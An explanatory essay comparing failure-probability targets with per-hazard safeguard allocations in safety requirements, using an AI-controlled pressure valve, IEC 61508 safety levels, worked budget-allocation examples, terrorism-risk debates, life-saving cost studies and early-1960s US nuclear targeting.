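# Failure-Probability Targets and Per-Hazard Safeguards in Safety Requirements for AI

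## Two ways to write a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a condition that a machine, plant or piece of software must meet before people may rely on it where a failure could injure someone. Such requirements appear in laws, technical standards, contracts and companies' internal rules. Most either limit how often the system may fail or list the dangers and prescribe a protection against each. Engineers in the process industries use both forms, often in the same document, and anyone drafting rules for artificial intelligence has to choose between them or combine them.

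Take an AI system in a chemical plant. It reads the instruments on a pressure vessel and can shut the valve through which gas flows in. If the pressure climbs beyond what the vessel can bear, the vessel may burst, so the system has to shut the valve in time. An engineer could write the requirement like this:

> The system fails to act in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

Or like this:

> For overpressure, provide two independent sensors, a relief valve and a monthly test.

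A demand is an occasion on which the protection has to work. A relief valve opens automatically above a set pressure to let gas out. The first version limits how often the protection may fail and lets the designer choose how to meet that limit. The second specifies the equipment, so a designer can comply without knowing how often it will fail.

Overpressure is the hazard in both versions. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. This is close to "potential source of harm", the definition that *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, takes from an international guide. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), by contrast, defines risk by the probability that the hazard becomes real and by its severity. A safeguard is anything people add to prevent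 a hazard or limit its harm, including the sensors, the relief valve and the monthly test. The first version of the valve requirement is a reliability target, which sets the highest permitted probability of failure for a whole system or for one hazard. The second is a per-hazard allocation, which assigns stated safeguards to each hazard on a list, whatever probability results.

### An allocation in force

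American rules for offshore oil and gas platforms follow the allocation form almost entirely. *Production safety system testing*, a section of the federal regulations (eCFR, as of August 2026), requires operators to test the automatic inlet shutdown valves on vessels every month, electronic pressure transmitters every three months and relief valves every year. A completed subsea well that stays disconnected from monitoring for more than six months must have three closed and tested pressure barriers. The section sets leakage limits for some valves, in cubic centimetres per minute, but no failure-probability target for any valve.

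The rule is based on a list that the industry drew up. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice for Analysis, Design, Installation, and Testing* (2001), which American regulators made binding by reference, recommends safety devices for each common component of a platform, such as pressure vessels, pumps, compressors and pipelines. According to the engineering reference PetroWiki, every component gets a primary and a secondary level of protection. An international standard with the same layout, ISO (1993), lists the undesirable events for a tank at atmospheric pressure: overpressure, underpressure, overflow, a leak and, if the tank is heated, excess temperature.

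### Failure on demand and failure per hour

The valve target is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. This measure suits protection that sits idle most of the time. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses it where demands come no more than once a year, according to *Concepts and Requirements*, teaching notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. For more frequent demands, and for systems that control the plant continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead, because a demand will probably arrive before anyone can repair the fault.

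The same AI system could fall into either category. If it monitors the pressure and shuts the valve only in an emergency, the right measure is failure on demand. If it adjusts the valve minute by minute to hold the pressure steady, a wrong output can itself start an accident, so the right measure is failures per hour.

IEC 61508 groups the permitted probabilities into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The NTNU notes and Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* give the same figures for both measures. The risk-reduction factor in the table is one divided by the probability of failure on demand.

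| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk-reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

"Fewer than 1 in 1,000" is the least strict limit for SIL 3. Measured per hour, that limit is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running.

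Neither figure alone gives the frequency of accidents. For protection that works on demand, that frequency is the number of demands per year multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. If the pressure runs away once in five years and the protection fails once in 1,000 demands, the vessel is left unprotected once in 5,000 years. If the pressure runs away every year, the same valve with the same SIL leaves the vessel unprotected once in 1,000 years. IET warns that an AI component may itself increase the number of demands on the safety system.

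For some safeguards, continuing to work can matter as much as starting. The NTNU notes give the example of a fire pump that fails to start in 2% of fires and, once running, fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Fires last three hours on average, so failures while running add another 3%, for a total of 5%. If a fire breaks out once every 20 years, the pump will fail to put one out about once every 400 years. Counting only failures to start would give once every 1,000 years. A shutdown valve that closes and then reopens fails in the same way.

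Whoever sets a target also has to decide what counts as part of the system. HSE's *Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes everything the function needs, even power supplies, and notes that the moving parts at the end of the chain are often the least reliable. Suppose the AI system misses 1 dangerous rise in 2,000 but the valve sticks 1 time in 100. The whole function then fails about once in 95 demands. A human in the chain has an even larger effect. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly in 1 demand out of 10, and allows 1 in 100 at best. An AI system that may close the valve only after an operator approves therefore cannot meet the 1-in-1,000 target, however good its own judgement is.

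The target also doesn't require the valve to stay open when there is no demand. A valve that was always shut would meet the target perfectly, but the plant would produce nothing. Rausand therefore gives a safety system two main functions, to act when a demand occurs and not to act when none has.

### Random and systematic failure

A spring weakens, a seal corrodes, a sensor's electronics age. These are random failures: nobody can tell when a particular part will go, but a large number of similar parts will show a steady rate, and from that rate an engineer can calculate. Assume that a valve sticks once in 50 years on average, with no outward sign. If technicians test it every month, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a month on average, and the chance of finding it stuck at a random moment is

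failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = (1/50) × (1/12) ÷ 2 = 1 in 1,200.

With a yearly test, the same valve would be stuck 1 time in 100. So the monthly test in the allocation matches the 1-in-1,000 figure in the target, at least for this one part and this assumed rate. HSE's rule of thumb for equipment that rarely faces a demand is that the test interval should be about a tenth of the time between failures and of the time between demands.

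A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacture, procedures or documents, and only a change to one of these removes it. For example, if someone types too high a pressure limit into the specification, the system won't respond until the pressure reaches that limit, whether the equipment is new or old. Monthly tests won't catch the error if they check the system against the same specification.

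Mistakes of this sort are common. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses control-system incidents, and its analysis is unchanged from the 1995 edition. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 incidents. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The sample is small and old, so the percentages can't be taken as rates for modern plants. But roughly three-fifths of the failures came from specification or from design and implementation, so they were in place before the equipment first ran, and spare hardware would not have found them.

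All software failures are systematic, since code does not wear out. They can still be given a probability, which is the chance that the plant encounters the circumstances that trigger the fault. Changing the feedstock or the operating routine therefore changes the probability, even if the code stays the same. Khlaaf goes further and calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software components through random failures. Under the standards, software accordingly qualifies for a SIL largely through the rigour of its development. Khlaaf sees an added difficulty for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. In 2023 she described determining failure probabilities for AI-based systems as an open problem.

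### Independence and common causes

The allocation for the valve specifies two *independent* sensors, and the benefit of the second depends heavily on that independence. If each sensor misses 1 dangerous rise in 100 and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same one once in 10,000. Suppose instead that 5% of each sensor's failures come from something the two share, such as a blocked pipe, a power supply, or a technician who calibrates both wrongly. Then both miss about once in 1,700, so adding the second sensor reduces misses by a factor of about 17 instead of 100. A failure in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure. Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) provides a method for quantifying its effect on hardware.

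The usual defence is to use different kinds of safeguards. HSE recommends diverse technology and separate power, cable routes and maintenance, and considers duplicate control processors of the same design extremely vulnerable. Two copies of one trained AI model reading the same instruments would also be vulnerable, because they can be expected to make the same mistake. A spring-loaded relief valve is a good safeguard to include because it needs neither the sensors nor the software. IET recommends a similar approach inside the control system, and expects many AI components to need a fixed, rule-based layer around them to block behaviour outside safe limits.

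Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer the designer relies on. Few pairs of safeguards in the same building, maintained by the same department, would pass this severe test without dispute.

### Whole systems, single hazards and mixed forms

Reliability targets differ greatly in scope. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power as a whole of about 1 death per year for every 10,000 people, which he took to be the risk that people accept in routine living. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites this limit as an example of a risk threshold. The NTNU notes set a limit for a workforce of fewer than ten expected deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, about the total hours that 1,000 people work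 in 50-year careers. A SIL applies to only one safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure is high.

An engineer can derive the narrow kind of requirement from the wide kind by division. If a plant with ten hazards is allowed one serious accident in 1,000 years, equal shares would allow overpressure to cause one in 10,000 years, though the total could be divided in other ways. If the pressure runs away once in five years, the protection can fail in at most 1 demand out of 2,000, which falls within SIL 3. The result is a list of hazards with a number for each, which is already much like an allocation.

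IEC 61508 mixes the two forms more thoroughly. Besides the probability, it sets a minimum amount of redundancy for each part of the system. The NTNU notes explain that the calculated reliability is uncertain, since the model may be wrong, the data may be poor and some ways of failing may be missing. The standard therefore restricts designers from choosing hardware based on the calculation alone. For example, SIL 3 has different requirements for two classes of part in which between 60% and 90% of failures are either harmless or caught by the part's own diagnostics. If the part is simple and has a good record, the subsystem must survive one fault. If engineers cannot completely determine how the part behaves under a fault, the subsystem must survive two. A computer running an AI model would presumably belong in the stricter class.

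IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) includes both qualitative and quantitative methods for choosing the band, so a figure such as 1 in 1,000 may rest on a judgement about how bad the accident would be and how often people stand near the vessel.

### What each form asks of its user

Anyone who accepts the 1-in-1,000 target has to produce evidence that the system meets it. Collecting that evidence from real operation would take about 3,000 years, because 95% confidence requires about 3,000 demands in a row without a failure and the plant has one demand a year. The evidence therefore has to come from simulated demands, failure records of similar parts, and calculations that combine the two. These methods assume that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, that the parts are similar enough, and that the calculations leave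 nothing out. An AI component makes this harder because its behaviour can change if it keeps learning in service, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

An allocation is easier to inspect. Someone can walk up to the vessel, count two sensors, find the relief valve and read the test log. But the user has to supply a complete list of hazards, with safeguards that work against each. PetroWiki describes the offshore safeguards as measures proved over many years of operation, and the method assumes that a given component functions the same way on every installation. A new technology has no such record. IET says that in complex systems, including those with AI components, accidents can arise from interactions between parts and follow sequences that the formal analysis did not identify.

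"Overpressure" covers several hazards. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, says possible causes include a failed control valve, a runaway reaction, thermal expansion of a liquid and an external fire, and that engineers should identify every scenario before they size the relief system. A relief valve large enough for a failed control valve may be far too small for a runaway reaction, yet an inspector checking it against the list of safeguards would still find it present, tested and in order.

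## How different allocation rules spend the same safety budget

Money a plant owner spends on a relief valve can't also pay for a fire wall, so every rule for writing safety requirements divides a budget, whether or not anyone intended it to. In the example below, allocating the same six safeguards under one rule leaves a plant with one expected death in 33 years, while another rule leaves it with one a year.

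The plant has three hazards. Without safeguards, a steam leak (A) happens 0.1 times a year and kills one technician, an explosion (B) happens 0.01 times a year and kills 100 workers, and a release of toxic gas (C) happens 0.001 times a year and kills 10,000 people in the nearby city. The expected harm, which is frequency times deaths, is 0.1 deaths a year from A, 1 from B and 10 from C, or 11.1 in total. Each safeguard cuts the frequency of one hazard tenfold, all safeguards cost the same, and the owner can afford six.

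### Four rules

A per-hazard allocation that treats all hazards alike gives each one two safeguards. This cuts the frequency of every hazard by a factor of 100, so total deaths fall by the same factor, to 0.111 a year. The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate how often each hazard occurs or how many people it would kill.

Suppose instead that the regulator sets a reliability target under which no hazard may occur more than 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. A then needs three safeguards, B two and C one, which uses the whole budget. The expected harm is 1.01 deaths a year, nine times as much as when each hazard has two safeguards, and almost all of it comes from C. A, the steam leak, gets the most protection because it is the most frequent hazard, although it kills only one person. American nuclear war planners used the same kind of rule in the early 1960s when they set a minimum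 damage expectancy, a required probability of damage for each target that determined how many weapons to assign to it.

The owner could also minimise expected harm directly by putting one safeguard on A, two on B and three on C, which leaves 0.01 deaths a year from each hazard and 0.03 in total. Finally, the regulator could set targets that tighten with severity: 10⁻² a year for A, 10⁻⁴ for B and 10⁻⁶ for C. The owner would need the same allocation of safeguards to meet them.

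| Rule | Safeguards on A, B, C | Expected deaths per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for every hazard | 2, 2, 2 | 0.111 | 900 years |
| 10⁻⁴ a year for every hazard | 3, 2, 1 | 1.01 | 3,300 years |
| Least expected harm | 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 99 years |
| Targets that tighten with severity | 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 99 years |

A uniform target can look attractive because, as the last column shows, no other way of placing six safeguards gives fewer accidents. A plant under the uniform target would very probably go a whole working life without an accident, while a plant that minimised expected harm would have about an even chance of a fatal steam leak within 70 years. Anyone who compared their accident records would prefer the first plant, although it is 34 times as deadly. A single limit on the whole plant's accident frequency has the same flaw, because the steam leak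 and the gas release each count as one accident.

### Why two of the rules agree

Each safeguard removes nine-tenths of the harm its hazard still causes. With no safeguards in place, the first would prevent 9 deaths a year on C, 0.9 on B and 0.09 on A, so it goes to C. C then causes 1 death a year, the same as B. The next two safeguards go to B and C and prevent 0.9 deaths a year each. All three hazards now cause 0.1 deaths a year, so the remaining three safeguards go one to each hazard, and each prevents 0.09. A seventh would prevent 0.009 wherever the owner put it. The owner can't gain by moving a safeguard when the next one would do equally well anywhere, a condition economists call equal marginal benefit.

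Equal marginal benefit here means equal remaining harm. Since harm is frequency times deaths, a hazard that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times as rare. The targets of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ fall by that factor at each step. Aviation regulators use a similar severity scale for airliners.

The agreement depends on equal costs and equal effectiveness. Let a safeguard on some hazard cost *c* and multiply that hazard's frequency by *r*, which is 0.1 in the example. If the hazard starts with expected harm *h*, then *n* safeguards leave *h* × *r*ⁿ. Treating safeguards as if they came in any size, the next unit of money reduces the harm by

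*h* × *r*ⁿ × ln(1/*r*) ÷ *c*

The total is lowest when this figure is the same for every hazard that gets any money. The remaining harm is then proportional to *c* ÷ ln(1/*r*), so the owner should tolerate more of it where safeguards are expensive or weak. A target based on severity alone doesn't account for the cost (*c*) or strength (*r*) of safeguards.

If each safeguard on C only halved its frequency, C would need ten to reach 10⁻⁶, which is more than the owner can afford. Meeting the targets for A and B and putting the other three safeguards on C would leave 1.27 expected deaths a year. The best division, with none on A, one on B and five on C, would leave 0.51. Cost can matter just as much. If a safeguard on C instead cost 100 times as much as one on A, the first safeguard on either hazard would prevent 0.09 expected deaths a year per unit of money.

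Severity-based targets also don't depend on the size of the budget. An owner who could afford eight safeguards would comply with six and have no reason under the rule to buy the other two. An owner who could afford only four could not comply, and the rule provides no basis for choosing which targets to miss.

### Shared failures, bad estimates and missing hazards

The calculations so far assume that safeguards fail independently. Suppose each still fails on 1 demand in 10, but a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables every safeguard on the same hazard. All the safeguards then fail together from that cause on 1 demand in 100, however many there are. Two safeguards on one hazard both fail on 0.01 + 0.09², or about 1.8%, of demands, compared with 1% if they were independent. Three all fail on about 1.07% of demands, compared with 0.1%.

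With two safeguards on every hazard, the expected harm rises from 0.111 to about 0.20 deaths a year. With 1, 2 and 3 safeguards, it rises from 0.03 to about 0.135. That is still the best division, but the equal split now leaves only about 1.5 times as much expected harm, down from 3.7 times. C now causes four-fifths of the remaining harm and occurs about ten times as often as its target of 10⁻⁶ allows. More safeguards of the same kind won't help, because the shared failures alone keep C at 0.1 deaths a year. But if the third safeguard on C shares nothing with the other two, the plant's total falls to about 0.046.

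Minimising expected harm also depends on good estimates, which are hardest to get for rare disasters. If the safeguards are again independent, but analysts underestimate the frequency of C a thousandfold, at once in a million years, their calculation puts two safeguards on A, three on B and one on C. The actual expected toll is then about 1 death a year, nine times the toll with two safeguards on each hazard. The equal split is never the best choice in this example, but estimation errors can't distort it because it uses no estimates.

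None of the rules protects against a hazard that is missing from the list. Suppose nobody has thought of hazard D, which is as frequent and as deadly as C. It adds 10 deaths a year under every rule, bringing the totals to 10.03, 10.11 and 11.01, so the choice of rule hardly matters. Looking for such hazards may be a better use of money than the last safeguard. If a search costs as much as one safeguard, the owner can fund it by giving up the one on A, which adds 0.09 deaths a year. If the search finds D, the owner can spread the remaining five safeguards over the four hazards and reduce the total to 0.4. On these figures, the search is worth its cost if it has even a 1% chance of finding D.

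### Hazards that somebody chooses

Protecting against other hazards doesn't make a steam leak more likely. But a saboteur can look for the weakest point, and so can someone who tries one request after another to get a model's help in making a weapon. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what such people will do next.

Suppose a defender has five safeguards to divide between two targets, worth 100 and 10. An attack on an undefended target always succeeds, and each safeguard halves the chance of success. In the past, 10% of attacks were aimed at the large target and 90% at the small one. Without safeguards, the expected loss per attack is therefore 10 from the large target and 9 from the small one. The defender minimises the total expected loss by putting three safeguards on the large target and two on the small one, which reduces it to 3.5.

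An attacker who sees this division of safeguards can expect to destroy 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 at the large target but only 2.5 at the small one, so he attacks the large one. With four safeguards on the large target and one on the small, he can expect to destroy 6.25 at the large target or 5 at the small one, and no other division reduces his best option below 6.25. But if attackers keep to their old habits, the expected loss rises from 3.5 to 5.1 per attack. With these numbers, the four-and-one division is better if there is more than about a 1 in 5 chance that the attacker responds to the defences.

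*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves a general version of the problem for sites that share a limited budget. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an attacker is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion. In the example with five safeguards, a split of four and one brings the possible losses closest together, although it looks more concentrated than three and two. The advice to concentrate against chance depends on the paper's assumption that impact is linear in the money spent. Where each further safeguard achieves less than the one before, as in the examples here, spreading the money is better even against chance.

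Many defenders must protect against both accidents and attacks from one budget. Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled a country that divides its money between defences against natural disasters and defences against terrorists, who adjust their effort. They criticised the "all-hazards" approach, which favours protections that work in every kind of emergency, because it doesn't explicitly consider how terrorists will respond.

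Another option is to measure how hard an attack would be. Wyss, Clem and colleagues, in *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*, base their measure of security risk on the difficulty of the scenario that suits the attacker best. In a later presentation, Wyss ranked scenarios by difficulty and consequence together. Measuring difficulty avoids guessing how often attacks will happen, though someone still has to judge what an attacker would find difficult.

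### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed to calculate the chance of reactor accidents. Its formula for terrorism risk multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds, and the consequence. In a 2010 paper, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this approach and saw no fundamental difference between judging probabilities for terrorists and for natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) tried to refute them with small invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

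In one example, an attacker will strike either port A or port B, and both sides initially believe that an attack has a 30% chance of success at A and 60% at B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each. Conventional analysis predicts an attack on B, where success is more likely, and puts the whole budget there.

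But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and he attacks B. Otherwise he tries A, where he succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while defending both ports lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can learn nothing that would change his choice, and one who can investigate both ports and prefers A if both attacks would work. Their figures give the following expected deaths:

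| What the attacker can find out | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't assign one correct probability to an attack on A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means defending both ports. If the attacker can learn nothing useful, defending both ports results in 60,000 more deaths on average than defending B.

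Publishing the analysis can make matters worse. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He avoids the two ranked most likely, because he expects strong defences there, and the two ranked least likely, because they may not work. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he read it. An attacker unsure of his own judgement might instead pick whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true.

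Records of past attacks can mislead even if nobody publishes anything. In another invented example, both elite and ordinary attackers succeeded about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 10 of their 11 type B attacks, and ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% of type A and 10% of type B. But elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and few of the type B attacks. In total, type A succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 and type B 110 times out of 1,011, which makes type A look about four times as dangerous. A defender who trusts these totals and strengthens the defences against type A pushes attackers towards type B, the easier attack for both groups.

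Ezell and Collins (2011) replied to these criticisms in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*, and Brown and Cox (2011) quoted and answered their points in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins complained that the critics had repackaged limitations already acknowledged in the 2010 paper, and maintained that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take into account knowledge they don't have. They also responded to the objection that toy examples might not scale up to real terrorism, arguing that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

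The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox had cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to argue that expert forecasts of political and military events tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell and Collins pointed to a military crisis-warning system with a standard of 80% accuracy. According to an evaluation that Brown and Cox quoted in response, naive models could come close to that standard largely by assuming that existing conflicts continue, an assumption that misses every new outbreak.

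Brown and Cox are right in their logic that a formula that omits what the attacker can learn may rank defences in the wrong order. But their numbers are invented, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in practice, and the complaint about toy examples is partly fair on that point. Brown and Cox also call better risk analysis easy without comparing their preferred methods with the formula on a real defence budget.

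### The price of a year of life

If a country divided its safety money to minimise expected harm, the last dollar spent on each programme would buy about the same amount of extra life. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collects American estimates from published economic analyses, which allow a rough check against this standard. It defines an intervention as any behavioural or technological strategy that reduces the probability of premature death in a given population, and compares interventions by net cost per year of life saved. The original analyses used different methods, so Tengs and colleagues revised the published figures to fit common definitions where they could.

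The list covered 587 interventions in medicine, injury prevention and the control of toxic substances. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports that the costs of toxin control alone ranged from zero or less, where a measure saved at least as much money as it cost, to $99 billion per year of life saved.

In a follow-up, Tammy Tengs and John Graham selected 185 interventions with national data and estimated that dividing the same money better would save 60,200 more lives each year, or that the current number could be saved for $31.1 billion less. Graham later called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder", and went on to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Heinzerling, a law professor who had submitted testimony opposing his nomination, examined the basis for the figures.

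Heinzerling's most damaging finding is that the study counted spending on measures that had never taken effect. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 into effect. Tengs said the study had assumed zero implementation for just 20 of its 185 interventions, so it must have counted at least 59 measures that were never in force as at least partly in use. The reallocation could then move their supposed cost to better purposes. Tengs replied that, according to experts the researchers interviewed, some firms might have taken such measures without a rule. Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would volunteer for controls this expensive. No agency had even proposed the $99 billion measure, a control on chloroform from paper mills.

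Some measures also appeared more than once. A summary by NCPA, a think tank, cites controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants as an example of waste, at $5.4 million per year of life saved. Heinzerling found that control five times in the follow-up's list. In the original study, two analysts' estimates for the same measure could differ by a factor of about 20. Arsenic control at glass plants appeared once at $2.3 million and once at $51 million, and a ban on one kind of foam insulation appeared at $11,000 and $220,000.

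Both studies also measured benefits in a way that worked against environmental rules. They counted years of human life and left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. They also discounted future years by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year today. Cancers caused by pollution often develop slowly and mostly kill older people, so preventing them saves fewer years per person, and those years are heavily discounted. Tengs defended discounting with a known paradox: without it, a planner could always save more lives by investing the money now and spending it later. Heinzerling replied that pollution controls can't wait, since people are breathing the air now.

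These criticisms seriously weaken the estimate of 60,200 lives. Even if it were correct, it would be poor evidence about regulators, because more than half of the gain came from medicine and less than 2% from moving money within the EPA. The wide spread in cost is harder to dismiss, since disagreements by a factor of 20 can't account for a range from below zero to billions of dollars. But the top of the range consists largely of measures that agencies rejected or never proposed, often because the costs seemed too high for the benefits, and to that extent the list shows regulators avoiding poor uses of money.

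### A floor for each person

Even an allocation that minimizes expected harm can leave a few people in much more danger than everyone else. Suppose that hazard A threatens a maintenance crew of ten, B the plant's 1,000 workers and C a city of a million. With one safeguard against A, two against B and three against C, each hazard kills an average of 0.01 people a year. Each crew member then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from A each year, while each city resident has a 1 in 100 million chance of dying from C.

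A floor is a minimum level of protection that everyone gets, regardless of its effect on total expected deaths. If nobody may face more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year, the crew needs a second safeguard. Taking it from C returns the plant to two safeguards per hazard and 0.111 expected deaths a year. The crew's expected deaths fall by 0.009 a year and the city's rise by 0.09, so the floor adds ten expected deaths for every one it prevents.

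The argument for accepting that loss starts from what each person could reasonably accept. A crew member gains 9 chances in 10,000 of surviving the year, while a resident loses 9 in 100 million. Compared one person at a time, a crew member left without the second safeguard would have a complaint 10,000 times as strong as any resident's. On this view, the owner may not add up a million small complaints to outweigh a serious one.

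The opposing view is that the tiny risks add up to real deaths. If a gas release kills 10,000 people, each of them loses as much as the technician would have, even though the risk was widely shared beforehand. The crew may also have accepted the danger in return for wages, while the residents probably were never asked.

Accepting ten deaths to prevent one seems excessive when the budget is fixed. Often the budget can grow, and then the floor is a good reason to add a seventh safeguard. With the first six split one, two and three, a seventh prevents 0.009 deaths a year wherever the owner puts it, so giving it to the crew leaves nobody else worse off.

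A floor's effect also depends on whether it limits average or individual risk. The Norwegian teaching notes limit the workforce's average risk to ten expected deaths per 100 million hours, or about 1 in 5,000 per worker per year. With one safeguard on A and two on B, the plant's 1,000 workers face an average risk of about 1 in 50,000 from the two hazards together. The plant therefore passes easily, even though the risk for the crew of ten remains 1 in 1,000. Only a limit for each person, or for each small group with the same exposure, would protect the crew.

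A floor for each hazard is harder to defend as fair, because people are the ones with a claim to protection, and one person may face several hazards. It also depends on how the analyst lists the hazards. If the analyst splits "steam leak" into "leak at the boiler" and "leak at the turbine", a rule of two safeguards per hazard gives the crew four safeguards instead of two, though the danger is the same. The better argument for such a floor is that the estimates may be wrong. When safeguards on C only halved its frequency, the calculation assigned no safeguards to A, so an owner who had underestimated A would have been unprotected against it.

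## American nuclear war plans of the early 1960s

In 1960 American military planners set a minimum chance of success for every target in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and assigned each target enough weapons to meet that minimum. They could instead have fixed the number of weapons per target, as a per-hazard allocation fixes the safeguards for each hazard. Declassified records show how their choice affected the number of weapons.

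A fixed number would not have guaranteed restraint. Burr recounts in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004) that a study presented to President Eisenhower in 1958 assumed one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and that the scale of the attack evidently appalled him.

### How many weapons a probability takes

Suppose each weapon has a probability *p* of destroying its target, and weapons fail independently. Then *n* weapons all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

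1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* covers everything that can go wrong, this chance is the damage expectancy. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) defines the term as the probability of achieving a given degree of damage, considering all operational factors and weapons effects. A weapon has to survive until launch, take off, get past the defences, land close enough to the target and explode. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time, *p* is only about 0.6.

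| Required probability | Weapons needed if *p* = 0.6 | Weapons needed if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 5 |
| 95% | 4 | 6 |

The requirement therefore doesn't determine the number of weapons by itself. A cautious planner who puts each weapon's chance of success at 0.4 needs five weapons to reach 90%, while a confident planner who puts it at 0.6 needs only four to reach 95%.

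Each weapon removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, so raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% takes as many additional weapons as reaching 90% did. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, explained this to Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, in February 1961. According to Burr, York said that lowering a 90% requirement to 70% would halve the force, while raising it to 99% would double it. The formula gives almost exactly the same ratios.

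### The first plan

SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack. It required at least a 75% chance of delivering the necessary weapons to each bomb release line, the point from which a weapon falls on its target. According to *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, this minimum came from a study of the forces expected in 1963. The study concluded that those forces could deliver the weapons with 75% to 90% assurance, and Eisenhower approved the lower figure.

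Planners went well above the minimum, adding weapons until each target had the desired assurance, and the average came to 85%. By the formula, 85% takes about 37% more weapons than 75%, and 97% takes two and a half times as many. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that 202 aim points had an assurance of 97%. Planners later kept 97% for only seven of them, but required 95% for another 215. The full force had 3,240 weapons for 1,060 aim points, or about three each, whereas two each would have taken 2,120.

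The damage criteria further raised the number of weapons required. They counted blast but left out fire and radiation, and they treated a weapon that missed its target as having done no damage. McNamara asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three 80-kiloton weapons, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki.

Planners also had to limit the fallout on friendly countries, which they calculated by assuming that only one weapon would reach each aim point. If they sent four weapons with *p* = 0.6, an average of 2.4 would succeed, and there was an 82% chance that at least two would. Planners sent four weapons in case three failed, but their fallout calculation assumed that three always would. McNamara saw the problem during the same briefing and thought that the fallout from several weapons on one target could be "fantastic".

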